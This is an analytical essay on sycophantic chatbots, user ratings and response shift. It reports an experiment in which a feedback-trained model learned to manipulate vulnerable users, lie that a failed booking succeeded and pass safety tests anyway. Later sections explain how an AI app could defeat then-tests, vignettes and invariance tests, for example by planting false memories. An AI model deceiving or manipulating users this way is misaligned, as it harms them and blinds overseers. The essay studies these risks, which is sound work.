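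An experiment can isolate the effect of the feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They collected conversations, trained the model towards those the simulated users liked and away from those they disliked, and repeated the process with the new version.

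The model started out behaving well in almost every situation. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded support. In a booking task where the booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In one version of the experiment, only 2 percent of the users in therapy-style conversations were gullible. The model learned to recognize them from background details and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else sound advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

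Two of the learned behaviours come close to changing what the user judges by. When the booking had failed, the model sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather, instead of admitting the failure. A user who gives up the trip no longer has a reason to give the failed booking a low rating. In another task, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers set those who tried it to enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, and the model learned to leave out the risks. In both tasks the rating rises because the user has changed, without any improvement in the service. But the researchers wrote the rules by which these users respond, and they call the smoking set-up unrealistic. Like the earlier simulations of recommender systems, the experiment shows that ordinary training leads systems to exploit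 such opportunities where they exist.

Real users also give higher ratings to chatbots that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Afterwards, those who had the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than the other group did, on a 7-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality, according to the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025).

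These people rated the chatbot after it had persuaded them that they were right, so they would naturally approve of an answer that agreed with them. The conversation may have changed their view of what happened in the quarrel or their standard for decent behaviour, and the experiment did not separate the two. Their standard for good advice may not have changed.

More flattery does not always bring higher ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two more sycophantic versions and an "objective" one. The ordinary chatbot had the highest average ratings of the four for both satisfaction and trust. The objective version scored lower than the ordinary one, with 3.76 against 4.41 for satisfaction and 3.73 against 4.26 for trust. Users became less confident in their opinion in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6 percent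 with the ordinary one, which may be part of what they disliked about the objective version.

When each person in an experiment tries several versions, researchers don't have to compare ratings from different people, who may use the scale differently. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

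### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

All these experiments with real people used single conversations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 UK adults who were assigned to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers tested what happens when a chatbot acts as if it were seeking a relationship, by showing emotion, joking, talking about itself and taking an interest in the user.

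The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to its internal calculations as it processed text. Adding the full vector made the model (Llama-3.1-70B) very warm, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They also added and subtracted half the vector and included an unsteered model, for a total of five versions. Each participant used only one. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session with one of the versions and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

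The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. All ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the gap |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 a week overall, faster with warmer versions |
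| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 a week overall, faster with warmer versions |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Rated only before and after the month |

People also found the warm versions 5.4 points more likeable, but the half dose of warmth did better than the full dose on engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship. The researchers scored 100 language models from 2023 to 2025 for the same behaviour and found a clear upward trend. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with 0.28 of the vector, not far from the dose people liked best. One would expect this if developers select for user approval, though the scores don't show why the models became warmer.

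At the end, participants learned that the chatbot would shut down, and they could leave at once or stay, unpaid, to say goodbye. About 44 percent said goodbye. The odds of doing so were twice as high as among people who had only one session. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions, so this comparison is only suggestive. The extra sadness also came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

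Four weeks with a warm chatbot did not improve people's scores for emotional or social health. The researchers calculated these scores from questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05, and by a non-significant 0.04 on social health. People who talked about emotional matters ended up with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who talked about policy. This may be because talking about policy helped, since the emotional group did no worse than people who had only one session.

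The trial therefore gives good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change what people want. People who used a warm version for a month were more inclined to seek AI companionship afterwards, whereas a single session had no such effect a month later. Carroll and colleagues would count this as a change in the user's cognitive state, but it is not a change in the standard by which users rate the chatbot or their lives.

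### Other studies of regular use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants' loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did the time they spent with other people. The trial had no comparison group without the chatbot, so the season could have caused both changes.

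In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported small benefits of voice over text and slightly more loneliness after personal conversations. In another version of the abstract, they reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Both versions report that people who chose to use the chatbot for longer were worse off at the end. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more.

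In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or social health overall, though a trial of this size could have missed a modest effect.

Participants also rated how much their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects, yet the group's scores over the three weeks showed no clear effect on their social lives. A similar mismatch in the dogmatism workshop led Howard to suspect a changed standard. Here it could equally come from people's beliefs about what a humanlike companion does to its users, or from effects on a few people that don't show in the group average.

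*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. The results depended on the questionnaire. People who increased their use of social chatbots later felt lonelier, according to a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, increased use did not significantly predict a decline, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The researchers call their analyses exploratory.

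Feeling isolated differs from lacking connections, so both results may be right. But a changed standard could also explain the difference. Someone who confides in an attentive chatbot every night may come to expect more of closeness and so report more isolation, even though they see their friends as often as before. A single question can't show whether this happened. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people who use the companion service Character.AI, links sustained use to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. It has a similar limitation because it measured wellbeing twice with only one question on each of six aspects, from life satisfaction to belonging.

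### Why the ratings of warm and cold chatbots converged

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users of a warm chatbot rated it 0.17 points less engaging with each session, while users of a cold one rated it 0.19 points more engaging. Over twenty sessions, that is a fall of about 3 points and a rise of between 3 and 4. The rise therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the convergence between the two groups' ratings.

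Kirk and colleagues interpret the decline as habituation, a form of hedonic adaptation in which people actually enjoy a warm chatbot less as they get used to it. People may also have got used to a cold chatbot and come to enjoy it more. The alternative is recalibration, in which the conversations were as enjoyable in the fourth week as in the first but people's standards changed. People with a warm chatbot may have come to expect charm and rated their conversations more strictly, while people with a cold one may have stopped expecting it and rated theirs more leniently.

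These explanations are hard to separate because each person used only one kind of model. Howard's warning about treatments that change one group's standard applies here. The 11-point gap in the first session comes from a fair comparison, but by the twentieth session a 60 from one group may not mean the same as a 60 from the other.

The helpfulness ratings rule out the possibility that people with a warm chatbot became stricter about everything while the others became more lenient about everything. The same people gave these ratings on the same kind of scale, straight after the same conversations, so such a change would have moved the ratings about 7 points apart, in favour of the cold versions. They did not drift apart significantly. But people can raise their standard for charm without raising their standard for usefulness. Helpfulness ratings also fell by 0.28 points a session in emotional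 conversations, perhaps because the advice became repetitive or because people came to expect more of it.

Mood ratings are better evidence of what people felt. Participants in the emotional conversations rated their mood just before and after each one, and the analysis accounted for the earlier rating. Anyone whose idea of a good mood had changed since the first week would apply the new idea to both ratings, so much of that change should cancel out. Mood after talking to a warm chatbot declined by 0.12 points a session, which suggests the pleasure did fade.

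People who used the cold versions rated them as more and more engaging over the month but showed no improvement in mood. These rising ratings more plausibly reflect recalibration than the falling ratings of the warm versions do. Still, a chatbot can become more engaging without improving anyone's mood, for example because people learn what to ask it.

Reconceptualization is possible too. People who used a warm version of the chatbot placed it 14.5 points further towards "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. The difference appeared by the end of the first week and then held steady. "Engaging" could therefore mean good company to someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend, and working well to someone who thinks of it as a tool.

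A changed standard would also affect one of the trial's most worrying results. The researchers classed 23 percent of participants as showing signs of growing dependency because their liking ratings for the chatbot fell over time while they became sadder each week when the conversations ended. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. If some of these people enjoyed the chatbot as much as ever but judged it by a higher standard, their ratings fell without any loss of enjoyment, and their attachment grew in the ordinary way. The mood ratings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, but nobody has checked whether it holds for individual participants.

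The cause of the convergence matters for how companies use ratings. Kirk and colleagues infer that ratings of single conversations exaggerate how much people will approve of a warm chatbot in the long run. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If the pleasure of a warm chatbot fades, fourth-week ratings are a better guide than first-week ratings. But if people adjust their standards to whatever chatbot they have, later ratings will make good and bad versions look more alike than they are.

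The health scores also depend on users' standards. Kirk and colleagues scored the final answers with weights estimated from the pre-trial answers. This assumes measurement invariance, meaning that answers relate to health in the same way before and after the trial, and the main text reports no test of it. If a warm chatbot improved people's social lives but also raised their standards, the scores could miss the benefit.

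### Less satisfied with other people

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to providing evidence of a changed standard. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal matters. Many of the topics involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, where uncritical support could do harm.

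People with the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-life social contacts than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale. They spent about as much time with others and did not feel significantly less understood by them. But the gap between how understood they felt by humans and by the chatbot was smaller. The neutral group felt more understood by humans by 0.56 points, and the sycophantic group by only 0.13. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that effortless understanding from a chatbot can raise the standard by which people judge human relationships. In an earlier experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them, though the effect was small.

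A higher standard would explain these results, but so would worse conversations with friends. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-centred than that of the other versions, and someone who follows such advice might see their friends as often as before but quarrel with them more. The researchers also tested whether the chatbot had lowered people's opinion of those they had fallen out with. In a further study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more, although twelve conversations over three weeks might.

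A statistical analysis attributed 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction to the narrower gap between feeling understood by the chatbot and by people. This fits the idea that users' standards rose, but the gap is based on self-ratings, so a change in how people rate understanding would distort it, as it does ratings of coping skills in therapy studies. The drop is also relative to the neutral chatbot, so it could partly reflect a benefit of talking to that chatbot.

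Even if people's standards did rise, they may have enjoyed their friends' company less (the treadmill) or only rated it more strictly (rescaling). Unchanged time with friends is compatible with both explanations.

Policy B in the last section raised users' reports by making them content with less. In this trial, people instead became harder to satisfy and judged other people more severely. That change would reduce the reward of a system rewarded for users' satisfaction with their social lives, but it could benefit one rewarded for repeat visits, because human company would seem less satisfying by comparison. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. None of these studies shows an AI system raising its users' reports by lowering their standards.

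### Tests that trials of AI systems have left out

No trial of an AI system appears to have used a then-test, anchoring vignettes or a test of measurement invariance to check whether users' standards changed. Such a trial may exist, since studies of chatbot use are numerous and spread across many fields.

Some studies come close to testing for response shift. *PAUSE* (2026), a self-reflection questionnaire for regular users of AI, asks how often they now check facts or think up ideas for themselves compared with before they used AI. This can distinguish someone who has lost a habit from someone who never had it. But the questions concern behaviour, and the paper warns that people's memories of their earlier habits are noisy and biased. The trial *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) lists as a limitation that showing people their scores may have influenced their later answers. *AI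 for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a factor analysis of answers to its wellbeing questionnaires at the start of the trial, which formed three groups, as intended. A test of invariance would also need answers given after weeks of using the AI tool.

Ibrahim and colleagues did notice one problem with comparing answers across their surveys. The first survey asked how inclined people were to seek advice from "an AI chatbot", while later surveys asked about the particular chatbot each person had been using. They judged that these questions measured different constructs and did not adjust for the first answer in their main analysis. The researchers had changed this wording themselves, and a change in what users mean by an unchanged question is harder to notice.

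Researchers could look for such changes in existing data. Kirk and colleagues asked the same 23 health questions before and after the month, and about 1,800 people completed the trial in randomly assigned groups. That should be enough to apply Oort's method and see whether any shifts appear only with warm chatbots. Verdam and colleagues applied the method to existing trials of psychological therapy. Researchers could also check who shifted most, which in Verdam and colleagues' insomnia data was people who had scored high on anxiety or sleep efficiency before treatment. This analysis would still miss people who had become stricter or more lenient about everything.

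Repeating a few questions would have addressed part of this. Before their first conversation, participants in the month-long trial rated their ideal AI assistant on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Asking again at the end would have shown whether their ideal had changed, much as Bedeian and colleagues used employees' ratings of an ideal workplace. In a preliminary study, Kirk and colleagues had 297 people rate ready-made conversations that differed in warmth. If participants in the main trial had rated one of these conversations on the first and last days, it would have served as an anchoring vignette. Suppose people with a warm chatbot rated it lower on the last day, and people with a cold one rated it higher. Boredom with their own chatbot could not easily explain this, though the conversation might really have felt duller to one group and livelier to the other.

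## When a changed standard is a corruption and when it is an improvement

A change of standard can make two ratings impossible to compare and still be good for the person who gave them. A test for response shift can help us judge whether the ratings are comparable, but not whether the change did the person good, because that depends on what makes a life go well.

The survivor of the car crash has come to care more about her friends than about fitness. She rates her life 7 by her new priorities and would rate it 5.5 by her old ones. A researcher who wants to compare her present life with the 8 she gave before the crash has to choose between those two figures. But the change in her priorities has probably helped her, because she now cares most about something she can still have.

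A therapy client used to rate herself 3 out of 10 as a mother and now rates herself 6, although she treats her children exactly as before. As a measure of her parenting, the rise is pure recalibration. But she also no longer lies awake feeling guilty, which is the relief she went to therapy for. A better score on a depression questionnaire would accurately reflect that relief, because excessive guilt is a symptom of depression.

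Suppose an app keeps reminding a man of people who are worse off. If he has incurable back pain, the reminders may console him, much as meeting sicker patients cheered the man with prostate cancer. But they may also keep him in a bad job that he could leave, as policy B did, and his standard could fall by the same amount in both cases.

In the last case, which is hypothetical, a woman expects less of her friends after months with an AI companion. She may have become more forgiving when they are tired or busy, which may have improved the friendships. Or she may have stopped asking anything of them because she takes her troubles to the companion, so she sees them less but is more satisfied with them. If standards changed at all in the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots, people came to expect more of others.

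### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers have long discussed whether such changes are good for people in their work on adaptive preferences, which are preferences that people form or change to fit their options. Vanier and colleagues list response shift as one possible effect of adapting preferences in this way.

The philosopher Jon Elster introduced the term in 1983 in *Sour grapes* (reissued in 2016), with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian who judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, because the fox doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them. Elster asks why wants should decide what is just if people tend to adjust their wants to what is possible.

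Elster distinguishes the fox, whose desires change without his awareness, from people who deliberately train themselves to want only what they can have, as Stoics and Buddhists do. In one of the chapter's epigraphs, S.-C. Kolm writes that the fox would be a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes. The therapy client is closer to the Buddhist because she works at dropping a standard she finds unfair, while a user of an AI companion who gradually persuades herself that her friends were never worth much is more like the fox.

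*In general, how do you feel today?*, a paper on ageing in India, summarizes a 2002 commentary in the *British Medical Journal* in which the economist Amartya Sen raised a similar problem about health. Sen argued that people's reports of their own health can mislead, because socially disadvantaged people may not perceive or report illnesses that an outside examination would find. These people need not have changed their standards, since they may never have had the chance to form others. The paper also gives the opposing view, that people's perception of their health is worth measuring for its own sake because it largely determines whether they seek care.

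Elster objects to adaptive preferences because of how they form, while the philosopher Martha Nussbaum looks at what the person has settled for. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) defends a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, and concedes that it includes things many women have not wanted for themselves. She holds that some existing preferences are bad grounds for social policy. To limit paternalism, she asks governments to make the capabilities available and let each person decide whether to use them.

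One of her examples is a consciousness-raising programme for women who had put up with poor living conditions. Afterwards they were far more discontented and protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. The programme would have looked like a failure in a before-and-after satisfaction survey, as policy C did in its ratings. Some philosophers suggest instead that the women may have preferred clean water all along and just not known they could get it, in which case the programme did not have to correct their preferences.

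### Disabled people's reports

Critics have used the idea of adaptive preferences to discount what disabled people say about their lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), some psychologists and philosophers think adaptation or response shift distorts disabled people's high self-ratings.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this reasoning is circular. To call a preference adaptive in Nussbaum's sense, a critic must already know that the person has settled for something worse. Whether disability makes a life worse is the point in dispute, so a critic who dismisses the testimony on this ground assumes the conclusion. Barnes asks for independent evidence, because without it the critic's judgment may rest on prejudice. The critic also has a good deal of testimony to explain away, since many disabled people say that they have benefited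 from their disability and like being disabled (Barnes 2009).

Elster's version does not justify a general dismissal either. Stramondo (2021) argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that both the autonomy-based and the wellbeing-based accounts rule out blanket claims that disabled people's self-assessments are distorted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that self-reports should be treated consistently. Moving abroad, marrying and having a child also change what people want, and few researchers discount what parents say about their lives for that reason.

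The objection is a persuasive reason not to dismiss the reports wholesale, but it doesn't show that disabled people's ratings are comparable with other people's. It also leaves open how disabled people's lives compare with the lives they would otherwise have had. Someone can know at first hand that her life is good without knowing how a different life would have gone. In a 2023 review, Avram Hiller found that most studies report somewhat lower self-rated wellbeing among disabled people than among others, and much lower for certain disabilities. He also found strong evidence that most disabled people have good lives.

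Much of the testimony reports facts about people's lives rather than how satisfied they are, and a more lenient use of a rating scale cannot produce such facts. Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and could swallow only puréed food, wrote in 1990 that she ran a psychotherapy practice, owned her home, travelled, and took her blender when she went out to dinner with friends.

How much adaptation improves a life also depends on what wellbeing is. Newly disabled people learn new skills, choose new goals, compare themselves with different people and get used to unpleasant experiences. Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists of good and bad experiences, so they count any of these changes as an improvement if it makes the person feel better. On desire theories, new goals help if the person is more likely to reach them. On objective list theories, things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement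 are good for people whether or not they want them. New skills can improve a life on these theories, but wanting less improves it only through the contentment it brings. If the companion's user is happy with shallower friendships, a hedonist could call her better off, while an objective list theorist could say she has lost something good for her, even though she no longer misses it.

The philosopher Jessica Begon argues that a preference may be rational and good for the person who has it, yet still be a poor guide to what society owes them. A man who has stopped minding that he can't get into the town library may be right about his own happiness, but the town may still owe him a ramp.

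### Choosing for a self with different values

People also have to decide in advance whether to undergo a change in their standards. In 2014 the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, are transformative, meaning that people cannot know what the experience will be like until they have it, and having it changes what they care about. They therefore cannot choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and judging how much they would like it.

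Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, addresses the second half of the problem. When he was deciding whether to adopt, his values at the time might have favoured staying child-free, while his values as a parent might have favoured adopting. He proposes that a person in this position think of themselves as a collective of selves with different values, and choose by a weighted average of what those selves want.

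Suppose a woman now rates a child-free life 8 and parenthood 4, but as a parent would rate parenthood 9 and a child-free life 3. If both sets of ratings get equal weight, parenthood averages 6.5 and a child-free life 5.5, so she should have the child. If her present ratings get more than 60 percent of the weight, she should stay child-free.

The result also depends on which of her selves are counted. If she never has a child, the parent who would have rated a child-free life 3 never exists. If we count only the selves that do come to exist, and assume her values otherwise stay the same, a child-free life scores 8 and parenthood still scores 6.5, which reverses the answer. All of these averages also require her two selves to use the same scale, which response shift puts in doubt.

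An AI system that can change people makes this worse, because it can create some of the selves whose preferences are counted. For example, a recommender could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If his two possible selves get equal weight, doing nothing averages −45 and showing him conspiracy theories averages 0, so the recommender would show them. Preventing the change requires giving his natural self about 65 percent of the weight.

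### Possible tests of a legitimate change

Perhaps we can judge the change by how it came about, without first settling what wellbeing is. One test is whether the person agreed to it in advance. The therapy client's change passes, since she asked for help with her self-criticism. But people also agree to changes that go badly. Parfit's would-be poet would gladly let an assistant push him into the life that makes him miserable. People can also benefit from changes they never agreed to, as the crash survivor probably did from her new priorities.

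Consent can also conflict with a later request. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. Her first instruction should probably stand if she is giving in to a craving, but probably not if her health problem has gone away, even though she gave the same consent in both cases.

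A stricter test would require both the earlier and the later self to approve. This protects Bob, because his natural self objects. But both selves can approve of something dubious, as another example from the same paper shows. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an assistant can get him to drink two by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. Both selves approve, because his score by the old target rises from −1 to 0, which is perfect, and two units are still better than one by the new target. Yet the anxious Charlie rates his situation at −5, because he worries more and still misses his target.

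One possible test is whether a standard changed for reasons the person can inspect. The fox could not have examined why he stopped wanting the grapes, so his change fails. A therapist who explains why a standard is unfair does well on this test, and an app that quietly adjusts its tone to lower expectations does badly. But the man in the bad job can inspect everything the app tells him and still be misled. The app is right that other people are worse off, and he may agree that this is a reason to be grateful, but it leaves out facts such as the availability of better jobs. The test also rejects harmless changes that involve no reasoning, such as gradually getting used to a wheelchair.

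Profit is a reason to scrutinize an influencer, but it doesn't settle whether the changed standard is a corruption. A private therapist is paid to change people, and many of her clients are better off for it. A friend who sincerely believes a conspiracy theory and talks Bob into it may gain nothing. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies build AI systems under economic incentives that often conflict with users' wellbeing. Profit matters most when it comes from the ratings themselves, because higher ratings are then weak evidence that the change did any good.

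### Eight objectives and what they permit

Carroll and colleagues studied the same problem formally. They modelled a task in which the person's standards can change, which they call a Dynamic Reward MDP, and compared eight objectives for it. The objectives differ mainly in whose judgement counts. For each objective, they worked out the best policy in five small examples. They call a task normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by all the standards the person could come to hold.

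| Objective | Standard used to score each step | Result in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standard at that moment | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person's standard at the end | Does so even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's standard at the start | Makes the unhappy man a poet |
| Myopic reward | The current standard, looking one step ahead | Shows users clickbait |
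| Privileged reward | One standard that the developers consider correct | Makes him a poet if they choose his ambitious self |
| Natural shifts reward | The standard the person would have had by then without the system | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current standard, but the system may not alter how it develops | Inaction in all five |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could come to hold | Inaction in four; frightens Charlie in the fifth |

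(In the clickbait example, inaction means showing ordinary news.)

Natural shifts reward is meant to prevent the lock-in that an early reward model can cause. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist but would lose interest on his own, then from the second step on, the reward comes from his natural self, the self he would have without the system's influence, and the system has no incentive to win him back. The method fails with the would-be poet because, left alone, he would never write and so would never lose his ambition. His ambitious self therefore scores every step, and the system keeps him writing even though, once he is at his desk, he rates each step at −10.

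Constrained real-time reward considers only policies that leave a person's standards to develop exactly as they would have without the system, and selects the one with the highest ratings. This rule is safe, but a tutor or a therapy chatbot could hardly work under it, since people use them in order to change.

ParetoUD is meant to allow some influence. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which means that every standard the person could come to hold must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing. The system can therefore do less when those standards disagree more. From the policies that pass, developers choose one that they cannot improve by one standard without making it worse by another. In Bob's case, each exposure to a conspiracy theory subtracts 110 points by his natural standard, so only inaction passes.

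Each of the eight objectives therefore either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. The examples are tiny, and the researchers judged right and wrong themselves, so the comparison shows that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Doing nothing is also hard to define for a chatbot that someone already relies on every day.

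A better formula may not exist. In another of the five examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. After it does, she feels energized and wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the ratings must either influence both or leave both alone. Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues are less sure about Diana, who may have a right to be left alone, but they conclude that the ratings alone may not determine the right answer. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves.

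The problem is easier when people change only how they use the scale. All the users' standards then rank the policies in the same order, as in the wellbeing app example with three policies. ParetoUD would select policy C there, and no one would have to decide which self is right. Developers would only need to measure how the standard had changed. When priorities change too, as they did for Bob and the crash survivor, someone would still have to decide whose priorities count, even if the change were measured perfectly.

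## Monitoring wellbeing reports in a system that learns from them

Most methods for detecting changed standards come from research on illness. A kidney stone may change what a patient considers severe pain, but an AI system can also talk with users about how last year went, describe other people's lives and suggest what a rating of 7 should mean. These conversations can affect the same memories and comparisons that researchers use to detect whether a standard has moved. Therapists can affect them too, but an AI system may be retrained every few weeks on thousands of users' scores. If developers train the system on the results of a detection method, training can favour behaviour that makes the method fail.

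### What a comparison group shows

An obvious safeguard is to give the wellbeing app to randomly chosen people and make others wait for it. Suppose the app follows policy B, which comforts users by reminding them that others have it worse and so keeps them in bad jobs. Users then report an average of 7.0, while people still waiting report 6.0. Because the company assigned the app at random, it can be confident that the app caused the difference.

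But the difference in reports is the change in wellbeing minus the change in the standard. For policy B this is −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1.0. An app that raised wellbeing by a full point and left standards alone would also produce 1.0. Comparing reports with the comparison group's cannot distinguish these two apps, and a larger group only makes the estimate of 1.0 more precise.

Health researchers have the same problem. Sawatzky, Kwon and colleagues (2021) warn in *Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making* that response shift can lead to the wrong choice between two treatments, even in a randomized trial. In their hypothetical example, open surgery on a heart valve may change patients' standards more than a less invasive procedure does, and so raise their scores above what their health justifies. Since surgery is usually also cheaper, a comparison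 of costs and scores could wrongly favour it.

Asking people how often they meet others can help show whether a change in reported loneliness is real. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Reported loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. A changed standard could explain this, since people without an assistant that answers at once may expect less of their friends. But the two-week group also reported more frequent meetings in person, and a count of meetings depends much less on a standard than a rating of loneliness does. That makes a real reduction more believable, although people who know they have given up AI may pay more attention to whom they meet and so report more meetings.

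### A false memory in the then-test

The then-test can correct policy B's score if users remember accurately. They began with a latent wellbeing of 6 and reported 6.0. The app has since lowered their standard by 1.5 points, so when they re-rate their starting state they give it 7.5. Then

recalibration = 6.0 − 7.5 = −1.5

adjusted change = 7.0 − 7.5 = −0.5

Both figures are right. Users have become 1.5 points more lenient and are half a point worse off.

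Now suppose the app also tells users every week how far they have come, until they remember their starting state as one point worse than it was. They re-rate it as 6.5, and the same subtractions give

recalibration = 6.0 − 6.5 = −0.5

adjusted change = 7.0 − 6.5 = +0.5

The half-point loss now looks like a half-point gain, and two thirds of the change in the standard is hidden. Even a false memory of half a point would have hidden the loss.

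The waiting group's then-test doesn't correct this error, because only the app's users have the false memory. A larger sample doesn't help either, because the error goes in the same direction for all users.

An app that stores mood entries could produce such a memory without any planning, by showing users true records of the worst days of their first month.

To make memory errors less likely, Sprangers and colleagues suggest tying the first rating to a moment that people will remember and comparing the then-test with statistical methods that don't use memory. A memorable starting point should reduce ordinary forgetting, but it gives less protection against a chatbot that keeps retelling that moment.

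### Vignettes and tests of invariance

If policy B has made users more lenient, they should rate Anna, the woman with back pain in the vignette, higher than they did before they had the app, provided they still imagine her life the same way. But an app that comforts people with the misfortunes of others has probably told them about many people like Anna. It may have described chronic pain as unrelieved misery, so that users now imagine her life as worse than before. That would lower her rating, while their more lenient standard would raise it. If the two effects cancel out, her rating stays the same and researchers wrongly conclude that users' standards haven't changed.

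An app that correctly tells users that many people with back pain live well could cause the opposite error, because Anna's rating would rise without any change in their standard.

Sprangers and colleagues advise researchers to choose vignettes that patients can relate to, because ratings of unfamiliar conditions can change for irrelevant reasons. But the problems users know best are also the ones they are most likely to discuss with a chatbot, so the most suitable vignettes are also the most exposed to its influence.

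Tests of measurement invariance miss any change that moves all the answers together. They could flag an app that made people more lenient only when rating their sleep, but they would miss one that led people to think "other people have it worse", because that thought applies equally to sleep, work, friendship and health.

Training on a questionnaire's total score makes such a change more likely. A system gains more reward by shifting every answer than by shifting just one, and it also avoids detection, since the test catches a shift in a single answer but misses a shift in all of them. The assumption that only a minority of questions have shifted is therefore least safe when a system earns reward from every question.

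*Critical examination of current response shift methods* compares 11 methods and concludes that none is best, which is a reason to use several. Agreement between methods is good evidence when they fail for different reasons. For example, forgetting can distort a then-test but has no effect on a factor analysis of present answers. But a system that talks to users about their past, other people's lives and their own life in general can bias several methods in the same direction, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence.

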